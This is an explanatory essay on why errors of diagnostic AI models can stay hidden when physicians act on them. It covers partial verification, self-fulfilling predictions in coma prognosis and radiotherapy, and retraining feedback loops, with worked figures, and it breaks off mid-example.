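# Why errors of diagnostic AI can persist when physicians act on them

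## How a diagnostic model is meant to be corrected, and the argument that it may not be

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in information about a patient, such as symptoms, test results or a scan, and outputs a diagnosis, a risk score, an alert or a recommendation. Developers build most current systems with machine learning, fitting a model to past cases with known answers instead of writing the diagnostic rules themselves. Such models make mistakes, as physicians do, and people usually expect that mistakes will be found in use and that the next version will improve as a result.

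A hypothetical case shows how this correction can fail. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The hospital's model puts her risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, at 1 per cent, but she has one. The physician has seen the model get such cases right for months, so he skips the CT scan that would have shown the clot, records a chest infection and sends her home with antibiotics. The clot dissolves by itself over some weeks, and she stays a little breathless, which she blames on her age. No one learns that the model was wrong, and the record of her visit looks the same as that of a patient who did have an infection. When the developer later retrains the model on the hospital's newer records, she is included as a patient without a clot.

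Her file lacks an error signal, which is a recorded observation that contradicts the output. A wrong output without an error signal is a hidden error. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued that hidden errors might stay in a system for good. Froomkin and Kerr were law professors, and Pineau was a computer scientist. This argument takes up the third part of the article, which is mostly about malpractice law. The argument is easier to judge after seeing how correction works.

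### Where the answers come from

A model learns from examples that pair an input with an answer, called the label. For a tumour detector, the input is an image and the label is a radiologist's verdict on it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on cases they kept back, a tenth of the total in the example that Froomkin and colleagues give. Both steps compare the model's outputs only with the labels, not with the patients' actual conditions, so a model that reproduces a wrong label is counted as correct.

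Some labels record events, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator as an example. The calculator predicts death and complications from 21 facts known before the operation. Its developers used data from 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, whose outcomes were already known. Labels can also be expert opinions, as with a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs. Its developers used 128,175 images graded by experts and checked the model against the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists.

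Training a model on expert opinions avoids the wait for patients' outcomes, but the model learns to reproduce the experts' judgments, including any mistakes they share. IBM's Watson for Oncology reportedly matched professional oncologists in 99 per cent of cases in one test. According to Froomkin and colleagues, however, the program was based on the treatment preferences of physicians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, not on patients' survival. Outcomes are stronger evidence, but they come later and are affected by the care patients receive in the meantime. The same article cites a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did survive unusually well, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A physician who used the score to send them home would have denied them the care that had kept their death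 rate low.

Language models write free text, so there is no single right answer to check their output against. Clinicians cannot compare every text with the evidence, since one vendor's system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore now also have a second model grade the first, using criteria that clinicians have written. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a note-taking system that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the criteria do not cover follow-up instructions, the note can pass, and retraining the system on such grades may make the omission more common. Their concern has some support, since eight designs of grading model did little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed.

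### What the scores measure

Suppose 1,000 breathless patients come to the woman's hospital and 100 of them have a clot. The model flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20, who are false negatives. It also flags 90 of the 900 patients without a clot, who are false positives. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 80 per cent. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it doesn't flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90 per cent. Both depend on the level of risk at which the hospital sets the model to flag a patient. If the hospital lowers that level, sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

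The AUC (area under the curve) avoids that dependence by measuring only how well the model ranks patients, which is called discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a clot has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still predict double the true risk for most of them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that miscalibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment.

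Calculating each of these figures requires a true label for every patient. If the hospital scans only the patients whom the model flags, it records the 20 missed clots as infections or as nothing serious. Its records then show 80 patients with a clot, all of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 100 per cent.

### Retraining, and how seldom it happens

Retraining means fitting the model again on newer records, usually in batches. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for deciding whether a retrained model may replace its predecessor, and tried them on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over five rounds they enlarged the training data from 8,134 to 16,268 samples, testing each retrained model on the same 4,067 patients, whom they had kept out of training. Sensitivity rose from 0.723 to between 0.742 and 0.753,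 while the AUC hardly moved from 0.922. In the last round they added 25,000 records with deliberately corrupted labels and measurements, about half of the training data by then. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and they rejected the model under their rules.

The AUC was still 0.912, so anyone who watched only that figure would have seen almost none of the damage. The test revealed it because the labels of the 4,067 patients had stayed clean. When a model has influenced the labels through the physicians who use it, a test set drawn from the newer records has the same fault as the training data.

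Most devices on the market do not go through even this, because manufacturers generally lock a device once a regulator has authorised it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), under rules by which a device is assessed at one point in time and a new submission is generally required for later changes. Manufacturers can have planned updates approved in advance, but few do. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in which 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such update, to Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lung. The retrained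 version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. In the European Union, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell a static model.

A locked model is not retrained, so retraining can neither entrench its errors nor correct them. The model in the invented case would keep estimating a 1 per cent risk for patients like the woman until someone noticed.

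Whether anyone can notice an error depends partly on how the work is divided between the software and the physician. *Valuing diagnostic AI* describes a scale that runs from software that only marks abnormal areas in an image, through software that might measure the plaque in a heart scan and leave the interpretation to the physician, to software that diagnoses on its own. IDx-DR, which reads retinal photographs and which the FDA allowed onto the market in April 2018, was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Everything short of that is decision support, where the physician serves as the safeguard. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that the legal distinction is so sharp, since a physician who reasonably relied on a prediction may be no more liable than one whose system acted directly. The distinction also blurs for correction, because a physician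 who never departs from the output adds nothing to the record that could contradict it.

### The argument of Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau

Froomkin and colleagues expect that once a model diagnoses measurably better than physicians, courts will treat its use as the standard of care, so a hospital without it will risk losing malpractice suits. In their argument, fewer physicians then train and practise in the specialty, and the databases fill with cases that the model itself diagnosed. As long as physicians still choose the treatment, the main problem is labelling. A new scanner with sharper images requires a new set of labelled images, but few experts remain to label them. Patient outcomes could be used instead, but collecting them is laborious and can take years. If the model also chooses the treatment, it is corrected using outcomes that follow from its own choices.

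If a set of symptoms keeps yielding the same wrong diagnosis and physicians act on it, where would the evidence for a different diagnosis come from? "If the answer is 'nowhere' then we have a problem," Froomkin and colleagues write. In their example, the system always recommends a drug for a type of cancer. Hospitals then collect no new data on radiation, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked better for some of the patients.

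Let *x* be a patient's findings, *a* the treatment and *y* the outcome. Records allow an estimate of P(*y* | *x*, *a*), the chance of an outcome given the findings and the treatment, only for treatments that some patients with findings *x* received. Suppose all of these patients received a drug and 60 per cent survived five years, but 70 per cent would have done so with radiation. A hundred records give a rough estimate of the 60 per cent and a hundred thousand give an excellent one, but neither set can provide an estimate of the 70 per cent because none of the patients received radiation.

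Froomkin and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a system already in use could simply learn from its mistakes. A program can teach itself Go because the rules are fixed and the winner is always clear. In medicine, a person has to define what counts as a mistake. With tumours, the facts may emerge only years later or not at all, since a patient with a slow-growing tumour can die of something else first. The system may be making errors all that time.

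Retraining may then make the problem worse. The system's early choices determine which examples exist later, so the newer data can favour the first choice even where another would have been better. The article compares this to predictive policing. Officers who patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily make more arrests there, and a model fitted to those arrests then directs more patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

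Physicians are the remaining check on the model's errors, but Froomkin and colleagues think it dangerous to rely on them without a comparison group of patients whose care the model did not influence. If everyone with the same findings gets the same treatment and does moderately badly, that outcome will look like the normal course of the disease. Neural networks add to the difficulty because one can trace their computations exactly and still not find a reason that a physician could dispute.

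The reasoning about the drug and the radiation is sound, and more records of the same kind would not solve the problem. But it depends heavily on the assumption that patients always receive the drug. If one hospital preferred radiation, or a tenth of patients refused the drug, some of the missing outcomes would be recorded, though not a representative sample of them. A trial elsewhere could also provide some. How much treatment still varies once a model is in use is an empirical question, and the article offers no measurements of it.

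Froomkin and colleagues call this argument the most speculative part of their article, in part because the events it imagines lie farthest off. They say retraining in a closed loop need not make a model worse, but they question whether anyone could be confident that its quality would hold, and they see a larger risk that it would stop improving. They also grant that medicine practised by humans has much the same problem. Ethics rules out control groups of patients with deadly diseases, and clinicians have had to revise their beliefs as new studies exposed the inequities in older research. But clinicians can criticise one another, and problems might take longer to find where one AI system dominates. Of the remedies they weigh, they favour a legal duty to keep physicians meaningfully involved.

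### When the records confirm the error

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop in which the outcome does reach the record. A system trained on outcomes predicts that certain cancer patients have a poor prognosis. Because of this, these patients receive palliative care, which eases symptoms, instead of treatment that aims at a cure. The patients do badly, as predicted, and the system is then retrained on data that includes the result. The prediction is self-fulfilling because acting on it brings about the predicted outcome.

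This error is harder to find than the one in the embolism case, where a scan at the time would have corrected the false entry in the woman's file. The cancer patients' files may be entirely accurate, but they don't show how the disease would have progressed under curative treatment, and no test could add that information. Comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes would suggest that the model was right.

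Challen and colleagues expected such loops mainly in systems that update very often or learn continuously. They listed them among medium-term risks and illustrated them with a hypothetical example. They also suggested that wrong outputs might go unquestioned because of automation bias, in which clinicians accept an automated system's guidance and stop looking for further evidence. This effect is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. People are also least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. If that is right, a more reliable model gets less scrutiny, and its remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

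The difficulty has changed little in seven years. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine-learning systems, notes that a recommendation may alter the outcome, so the outcome needed to validate it may never be observable. One workaround in the review uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and compares them with the predictions. This helps only to the extent that the radiologists reached their diagnoses without relying on the diagnostic model.

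### Four claims that evidence can test

An error becomes hidden if physicians follow the output and no contradicting observation reaches the record. It lasts if retraining does not remove it and no outsider detects it. The argument requires all four conditions, and each could independently be false.

1. Physicians follow wrong outputs. Experimenters can show physicians outputs that are wrong on purpose and compare their diagnoses with those of colleagues who see no output. How uniformly physicians follow matters as much as how often, since a few dissenters would supply data on the alternative.
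2. Once a physician has followed a wrong output, the error signal is missing. This must vary with the disease. Had the woman's clot grown, she might have been back within days, and a scan would have settled the matter. Testing the claim takes some way of estimating outcomes that nobody recorded.
3. Retraining on the resulting records leaves the error in place or strengthens it. Mathematics and simulation suit this claim, because there the investigator knows every patient's true condition.
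4. Outside observers cannot tell. The histories of deployed systems can show whether hospitals, manufacturers, researchers or regulators did find errors, and how long they took. One official channel looks weak from the start: the FDA's database of adverse events, as Afdideh and colleagues point out, cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because a gradual loss is not a reportable event.

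## Which errors leave no trace and which expose themselves

Physicians often discover a false alarm by acting on it, because they order a test and it shows that the patient is well. If they follow a false reassurance, they order no test, so the disease has to be discovered some other way. In both cases, treatment can change the outcome that would have shown whether the model was right.

### A missed disease and no further test

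Emergency physicians sometimes mistake a stroke for a benign inner ear disorder. If they suspect a stroke, they order an MRI scan and the right diagnosis enters the record. If they don't, the patient often goes home without a scan. The neurologist Rastall points out in *AI on AI* (2025) that the mistake then stays invisible unless the patient returns to the same hospital and a physician notices the connection and comments on it. Otherwise, as in the embolism case, the file looks like that of a correctly diagnosed patient.

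Even when some patients return, the hospital's figures can be badly wrong. Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill. It flags 600 patients, and the hospital tests only those 600, finding 300 ill and 300 healthy. The other 200 ill patients go home. Later, 20 of them return and receive the right diagnosis, and a physician links each case to the first visit.

| | True figure | Figure in the records |
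|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 320 |
| Sensitivity | 300/500 = 60% | 300/320 = 94% |
| Specificity | 9,200/9,500 = 96.8% | 9,380/9,680 = 96.9% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 300/600 = 50% | 300/600 = 50% |
| Unflagged patients who are ill | 200/9,400 = 2.1% | 20/9,400 = 0.2% |

The model misses two in five ill patients, but from the records it appears to miss only one in sixteen. A far worse model would not be obvious from the records either. If it found only 150 of the 500 ill patients and a tenth of the other 350 returned, its recorded sensitivity would be 150/185, or 81 per cent. In general, if *s* is the true sensitivity and *r* is the share of missed patients whose disease reaches the record, the recorded sensitivity is *s*/(*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). The hospital cannot calculate *s* without knowing *r*, and its records identify only the missed patients who came back.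 To find *r*, it would have to test some of the patients the model had not flagged.

Statisticians call this partial verification. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) explains that the error in specificity arises when researchers leave untested patients out of the calculation. In the example, the only healthy patients with a test result are the 300 whom the model flagged, so this method would give a specificity of zero, and someone would surely ask why. A hospital that counts untested patients as healthy instead gets 96.9 per cent, which is close to the true specificity and does not reveal that the sensitivity is wrong.

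Medical researchers have worked with such data for decades, often without noticing. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* collects several counts. One found partial verification in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another found it in 54 per cent of 112 studies in major journals. Studies of AI have the same weakness. Researchers who evaluate ultrasound models for thyroid lumps generally have laboratory confirmation only for the lumps that surgeons removed. According to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (2026), this was the most frequent source of bias in the studies reviewed, and the models' reported performance is probably optimistic.

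Statisticians have developed corrections for the missing results. These would be useful in prostate cancer screening, for instance, where men usually have a biopsy only if their level of PSA, a blood marker, exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. But *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a 2008 simulation study, found that the corrections fail when there are few known false negatives. They would probably fail for a hospital that knows of only 20.

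### A false alarm, tested or treated

In the example, the hospital finds every false positive because it tests everyone the model flags. When it retrains the model, it has correct labels for all 300 false positives but wrong labels for 180 of the 200 false negatives. Retraining can therefore reduce false positives, but the new data contain very little about the patients the model missed.

A confirming test exposes a false alarm only if the test is reliable and its reader judges it independently of the first result. Pavlou and colleagues note that a reader who knows the first result was positive may search the second test harder for signs of disease. A test that misses disease can also make a correct alarm look false. In one study of chest CT for COVID-19, the researchers compared each scan with a single PCR test, which can miss an early infection. They calculated a specificity of 25 per cent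 for CT and acknowledged that this may have been too low.

If the physician treats the patient without a confirming test, a false alarm can look like a cure. The woman with the embolism improved after taking antibiotics for an infection she didn't have, so her file records a successfully treated infection. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (2009) gives several reasons why physicians draw the wrong conclusion from such recoveries. Many illnesses improve by themselves, and patients tend to seek help when their symptoms are at their worst, so the next measurement is likely to be better anyway. Confident practitioners may also ask leading follow-up questions that prompt patients to say the treatment worked. The physician sees a sign of the error only if the patient fails to improve, and even then he may blame the drug instead of the diagnosis.

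When a model forecasts an event instead of naming a disease, treatment has the opposite effect and can make correct warnings look false in the record. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Physicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which may prevent the drop. Suppose the model warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would have had the drop without treatment, and treatment prevents it in 40 of those 60. The record then shows 20 correct warnings and 80 false ones, because the 40 patients protected by treatment look the same as the 40 who were never in danger. A developer who retrains the model on this record will lower its risk estimates for patients who needed the warning.

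### A prediction of death that ends treatment

Physicians who care for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest have a harder problem. The patient's brain has gone without oxygen, and physicians use tests of brain activity to predict whether he will recover. A positive result indicates a poor outcome, meaning death, a vegetative state or another lasting disorder of consciousness. The physicians and the family may then decide to withdraw life support. After the first 24 hours, such decisions are the main cause of death in these patients.

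In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) use a fictional patient, Hans, to show how withdrawing treatment can hide a test's error. Hans is 62, his tests suggest severe brain damage, and he dies after his physician and family agree to withdraw treatment. He would have died then whether the tests were right or wrong. They set out the feedback from positive and negative results in two tables, which are combined below.

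| Test result | Outcome if treatment continued | What physicians do | What they observe | Feedback on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct | Poor | Withdraw treatment | Death | Unreliable |
| Positive, wrong | Good | Withdraw treatment | Death | Unreliable |
| Negative, correct | Good | Continue treatment | Good outcome | Reliable |
| Negative, wrong | Poor | Continue treatment | Poor outcome | Reliable, with an error signal |

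The two positive results lead to different types of self-fulfilling prediction. If the patient would otherwise have recovered, the prediction changed his outcome, and Mertens and colleagues call it transformative. If he would have done badly anyway, the prediction changed only how the outcome came about, and they call it operative. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, illustrates the difference with two more invented patients, Avery and Blake, who both die after physicians withdraw treatment. Avery would have died anyway, while Blake would have survived without severe disability.

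Clinicians worry mainly about patients like Blake, for moral reasons, but cases like Avery's are also useless as evidence because no one can tell the two apart afterwards. Suppose physicians withdraw treatment from 100 patients with positive results and all 100 die. All 100 predictions will be recorded as correct, even if 30 of the patients could have recovered. Correct predictions normally count in a test's favour, but here a wrong prediction would have led to the same death. Mertens and colleagues therefore advise researchers to hesitate before stating a precise specificity for any such test if some of the patients died after withdrawal.

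There are a few ways to detect such errors. A pathologist can examine the brain after death for signs of the predicted damage. Sometimes a patient whom physicians expected to die starts breathing after they remove the ventilator, and Mertens counts his survival as a sign of error. Continuing treatment despite the positive result would test the prediction directly, but if the prediction is correct, this may leave the patient in the condition the family wanted to spare him. Mertens and colleagues conclude that good care often requires physicians to act in a way that destroys the evidence of whether the prediction was correct.

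A prediction can have this effect even when it does not make death certain. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. Its model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance. He and others like him don't get ECMO and die, and the retrained model puts the chance at 0 per cent. If ECMO technology has improved in the meantime, the hospital will not find out that such patients could now survive.

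### How the error passes into new tests

Mertens and colleagues describe three ways hidden errors can pass from an old test to a new one, so replacing a faulty test may not eliminate its errors.

The error can enter while researchers are still evaluating the new test. Suppose they are developing a machine-learning system that predicts outcomes from continuous recordings of brain activity, or EEG. Good practice requires them to keep its predictions from the treating physicians, who therefore rely on an established test, such as one that measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation and has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7 per cent. If that test wrongly indicates a poor outcome and the physicians withdraw treatment, the researchers record a death and compare it with the new system's prediction. A system that correctly predicted recovery will then appear to have made a mistake. As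 a result, the new system looks more accurate the more often it repeats the established test's false positives.

An error can also go unnoticed when the treating physicians see the results of the new test during a study. They may see them because the EEG machine stands in the patient's room or because they belong to the research team. If the researchers suspect that a certain pattern means a poor outcome, a physician may withdraw treatment partly because of that pattern, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the suspicion. In one review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the results from the treating physicians. But withholding the results can also harm the patient, since an EEG may show seizures that physicians could treat. Mertens and colleagues recommend removing a patient from the study data once physicians have used the new test in the patient's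 care.

The error can also pass to later versions of the new test once it is in routine use. Each patient adds an EEG recording and an outcome to the hospital's files, which a developer needs to train the next version. But every patient whose treatment stopped because of a false positive appears there as a correct prediction. Retraining at best leaves the bias as it was, and at worst makes the test increasingly likely to predict a poor outcome. A developer could leave out all records that an existing test had influenced, but might then have too few. Mertens and colleagues suggest collecting data in countries where physicians seldom withdraw treatment, though differences in resuscitation and intensive care make the results hard to compare.

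In all three situations, the new test's false positive rate will probably look lower than it is. The third is closest to what Froomkin and colleagues feared, because the system helps produce its own training data. The other two can occur without retraining, so locking the model would not prevent them.

Mertens and colleagues also expect predictions to drift towards pessimism. When physicians wrongly predict a good outcome, they and the family see the result, which may be a patient who survives in a state he would never have accepted. When they wrongly predict a poor outcome, they see only the death they expected. Physicians who regularly face only the first error have a reason to lean towards the second. People also tend to put avoiding a great harm ahead of securing a benefit of similar size, which would add to the pessimism. This account is plausible, but Mertens and colleagues do not show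 that predictions have grown more pessimistic over time.

### When the physician's orders count as the outcome

In the coma cases the prediction affects the patient's body, but a prediction can also make itself look correct by affecting only the label. Suppose a hospital's database counts a patient as having sepsis if a physician has ordered blood cultures and antibiotics and an organ is working poorly. A model issues a sepsis alert for a dehydrated patient whose kidneys are working poorly. The physician orders the cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, and the patient now meets the definition. Without those orders, the patient would not have met it, and the alert would have counted as a false positive.

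Conversely, if a low score leads the physician not to order cultures for a patient who has sepsis, the patient does not meet the definition and the database counts the low score as correct.

Pavlou and colleagues describe a related fault, incorporation bias, in which the test under study helps determine the answer researchers score it against. One of their examples is a study of scans for blocked shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The researchers treated a shunt as blocked if neurosurgeons decided to operate on it, but the neurosurgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. The researchers had no independent standard, and they acknowledged they might have overestimated the scans' sensitivity.

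Errors of this type are easier to find afterward than those in coma prognosis. The dehydrated patient's temperature, blood tests and culture results are still in the file, and a reviewer who ignored the physician's orders might conclude that the patient did not have sepsis. But someone has to do that review, and an automated comparison of alerts with labels gives no reason to start one.

### The asthma error, which could have exposed itself

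As in these cases, treatment had distorted the training data of the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. But following that model would have exposed its error rather than hidden it.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models from the records of 14,199 patients in 78 American hospitals. They wanted to find patients whom physicians could safely treat at home. The models looked accurate, since most of them could pick out about 435 of the 4,352 test patients as the safest, and all but one or two of those survived. But all the patients had been treated in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

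For patients with asthma that assumption was wrong, and the researchers found out before any physician used the models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a program that learned readable rules produced one saying that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because most pneumonia patients with asthma were admitted at once. The neural network was the most accurate model, but it had surely learned the same pattern. The team could correct it for asthma but could not tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights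 they could read and change. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to the 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, and suspected the same cause.

If physicians had followed the neural network and sent patients with asthma home, more of them would have died without intensive care, contradicting the prediction. Retraining on complete records would then have raised the estimated risk for asthma. Acting on the prediction would have made the predicted outcome less likely for these patients, whereas it brings about the predicted outcome for the coma patient.

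The records would have exposed the error only if they had been complete. The database that Cooper and colleagues used recorded only deaths in hospital and contained no patients treated at home. Someone who died at home would not have appeared in it, although a patient who got worse and was admitted later might have. One death would not have been enough to reveal the error either, because a predicted risk of 2 per cent implies two deaths in every 100 patients. Someone would have had to compare death rates among many patients with asthma, and by then some patients who could have lived would have died, whereas the readable rule revealed the error without such deaths.

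### Whether outcomes surface in the end

Mertens gives four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction. Someone must find it credible and act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome must occur as a result. The case of the coma patient meets these conditions, but the missed stroke does not, because the prediction did not cause the stroke. Both cases fit a broader rule that a wrong output stays hidden if acting on it either prevents the observation that would contradict it or produces one that agrees with it, and if nobody later links a contradicting event to the output.

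Serious diseases get worse, so diagnostic errors often come to light when the disease is acute and the patient stays in hospital. Rastall cites a sepsis model whose failures doctors noticed quickly because patients with sepsis deteriorate fast. He also cites IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments that oncologists recognised as unsafe. But if the patient goes home, he thinks an error could go unnoticed for years. Even if the patient died, he argues, there would be no way to link the death to the AI's decision.

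That last claim is too strong. A health system that kept the model's outputs and had access to death records and other hospitals' files could count the strokes among patients it had sent home with a diagnosis of inner ear disease. If these patients had more strokes than comparable people without that diagnosis, physicians must have missed some, even if nobody had noticed the individual cases. Rastall himself cites such a method, symptom-disease pair analysis, which searches large databases for harm from misdiagnosis. So a missed stroke may be detectable later, but only if it causes a further event that somebody records. The model may also remain in use for years before anyone does the analysis. If the disease clears up by itself, as the woman's clot did, there may be no event to find.

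For the coma patient, the objection fails for a different reason. He dies soon after physicians withdraw treatment, which agrees with the prediction, and further follow-up cannot change that. Evidence about the test would have to come from examining the brain after death or from patients with the same result whose treatment continued.

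## Mathematical results: how a harmful model can keep scoring well

A harmful model can score better after release than before, even when the hospital records every patient's outcome correctly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified setting.

These results concern models that estimate a patient's chance of an event, such as surviving six months or having a heart attack. Physicians often use these estimates to decide whom to treat. They may give cholesterol drugs to patients at the highest risk, but reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good outlook. In small cell lung cancer, for example, physicians use prognostic scores to avoid treating patients who they expect won't benefit.

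### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a medical centre offers palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people, so the centre decides to keep it for those with the longest expected survival, for whom the side effects seem easier to justify. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grew before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit and giving it to those who don't.

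A hypothetical example shows how the AUC changes. Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast tumours survive six months. The model learns these rates exactly, and the centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50 per cent. Patients with fast tumours therefore no longer receive it, and 20 of the 100 survive six months.

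| | Everyone treated | Model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: survived, died | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Fast tumours: survived, died | 40, 60 | 20, 80 |
| Overall survival | 100/200 = 50% | 80/200 = 40% |
| Sensitivity: share of survivors with slow tumours | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Specificity: share of deaths with fast tumours | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model gives only two scores, one for each type of tumour, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show this in an appendix to the preprint of the same paper. The model predicts survival, so sensitivity is the share of survivors who had the higher score.

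Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. All the additional deaths occur among patients who already had the lower score, so the score separates survivors from patients who died more clearly.

The model's predictions matched the records it learned from. It correctly predicted each group's survival with radiotherapy, but the centre needed to know how much radiotherapy changed survival. In the embolism case, by contrast, the output itself was wrong.

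### When a rising AUC means harm

The proof concerns a model with one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and a single treatment. Before the model's release, physicians treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the event exceeds a threshold, and the threshold lies between the two groups' predicted chances. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

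van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC after release is at least as high as before. This is a statement about a score across all patients, whereas Mertens used the term for a prediction that brings about one patient's outcome. They call a model harmful if either group does worse under the new policy than under the old one. Since the other group's treatment doesn't change, harm to one group also worsens the average.

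Their Proposition 5 gives conditions under which the AUC will hold up. The model is always self-fulfilling if treatment never makes the predicted event less likely in either group, and never self-fulfilling if treatment makes it less likely in both. This is because only the higher-scoring group is treated once the model is in use. Suppose treatment makes the event more likely. If everyone was treated before, the lower-scoring group loses treatment and has fewer events. If no one was treated before, the higher-scoring group gains treatment and has more events. Either change shifts the difference between the groups in the direction the model predicted, however well or badly it ranked patients in the old records.

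The model does harm exactly when the policy based on it takes a treatment away from a group the treatment was helping, or gives a treatment to a group the treatment hurts (Proposition 7). This condition does not include the model's accuracy on past records, so a model can pass tests at several other hospitals and the policy based on it can still make patients worse off.

Under these assumptions, one can work out whether the model helped or harmed from the earlier policy, the meaning of the event and the direction in which the AUC moved:

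| Event the model predicts | Whom physicians treat now | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Desirable, such as survival | Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
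| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row. Nothing changed for patients with slow tumours, so the AUC could rise only because patients with fast tumours did worse.

In that example, radiotherapy helps only the patients who lose it. To test whether a harmful model needs such extreme conditions to keep scoring well, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after release for many combinations of baseline risk and treatment effect. Their main results include only combinations in which treatment helps on average, since trials usually have to show this before a treatment reaches the market. They found harmful models with a rising AUC even when the treatment effect was moderate or similar in both groups, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such models therefore don't require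 extreme conditions, though the calculation doesn't measure how often hospitals use one.

### A helpful model that appears to deteriorate

Conversely, a helpful model can score poorly when physicians use it to prevent what it predicts. Suppose 100 people have a high risk of a heart attack and 100 have a low risk, and none of them takes a cholesterol drug. Over ten years, 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second have a heart attack. A model that flags the first group has a sensitivity of 30/40, or 0.75, and a specificity of 90/160, or 0.56, which gives an AUC of 0.66.

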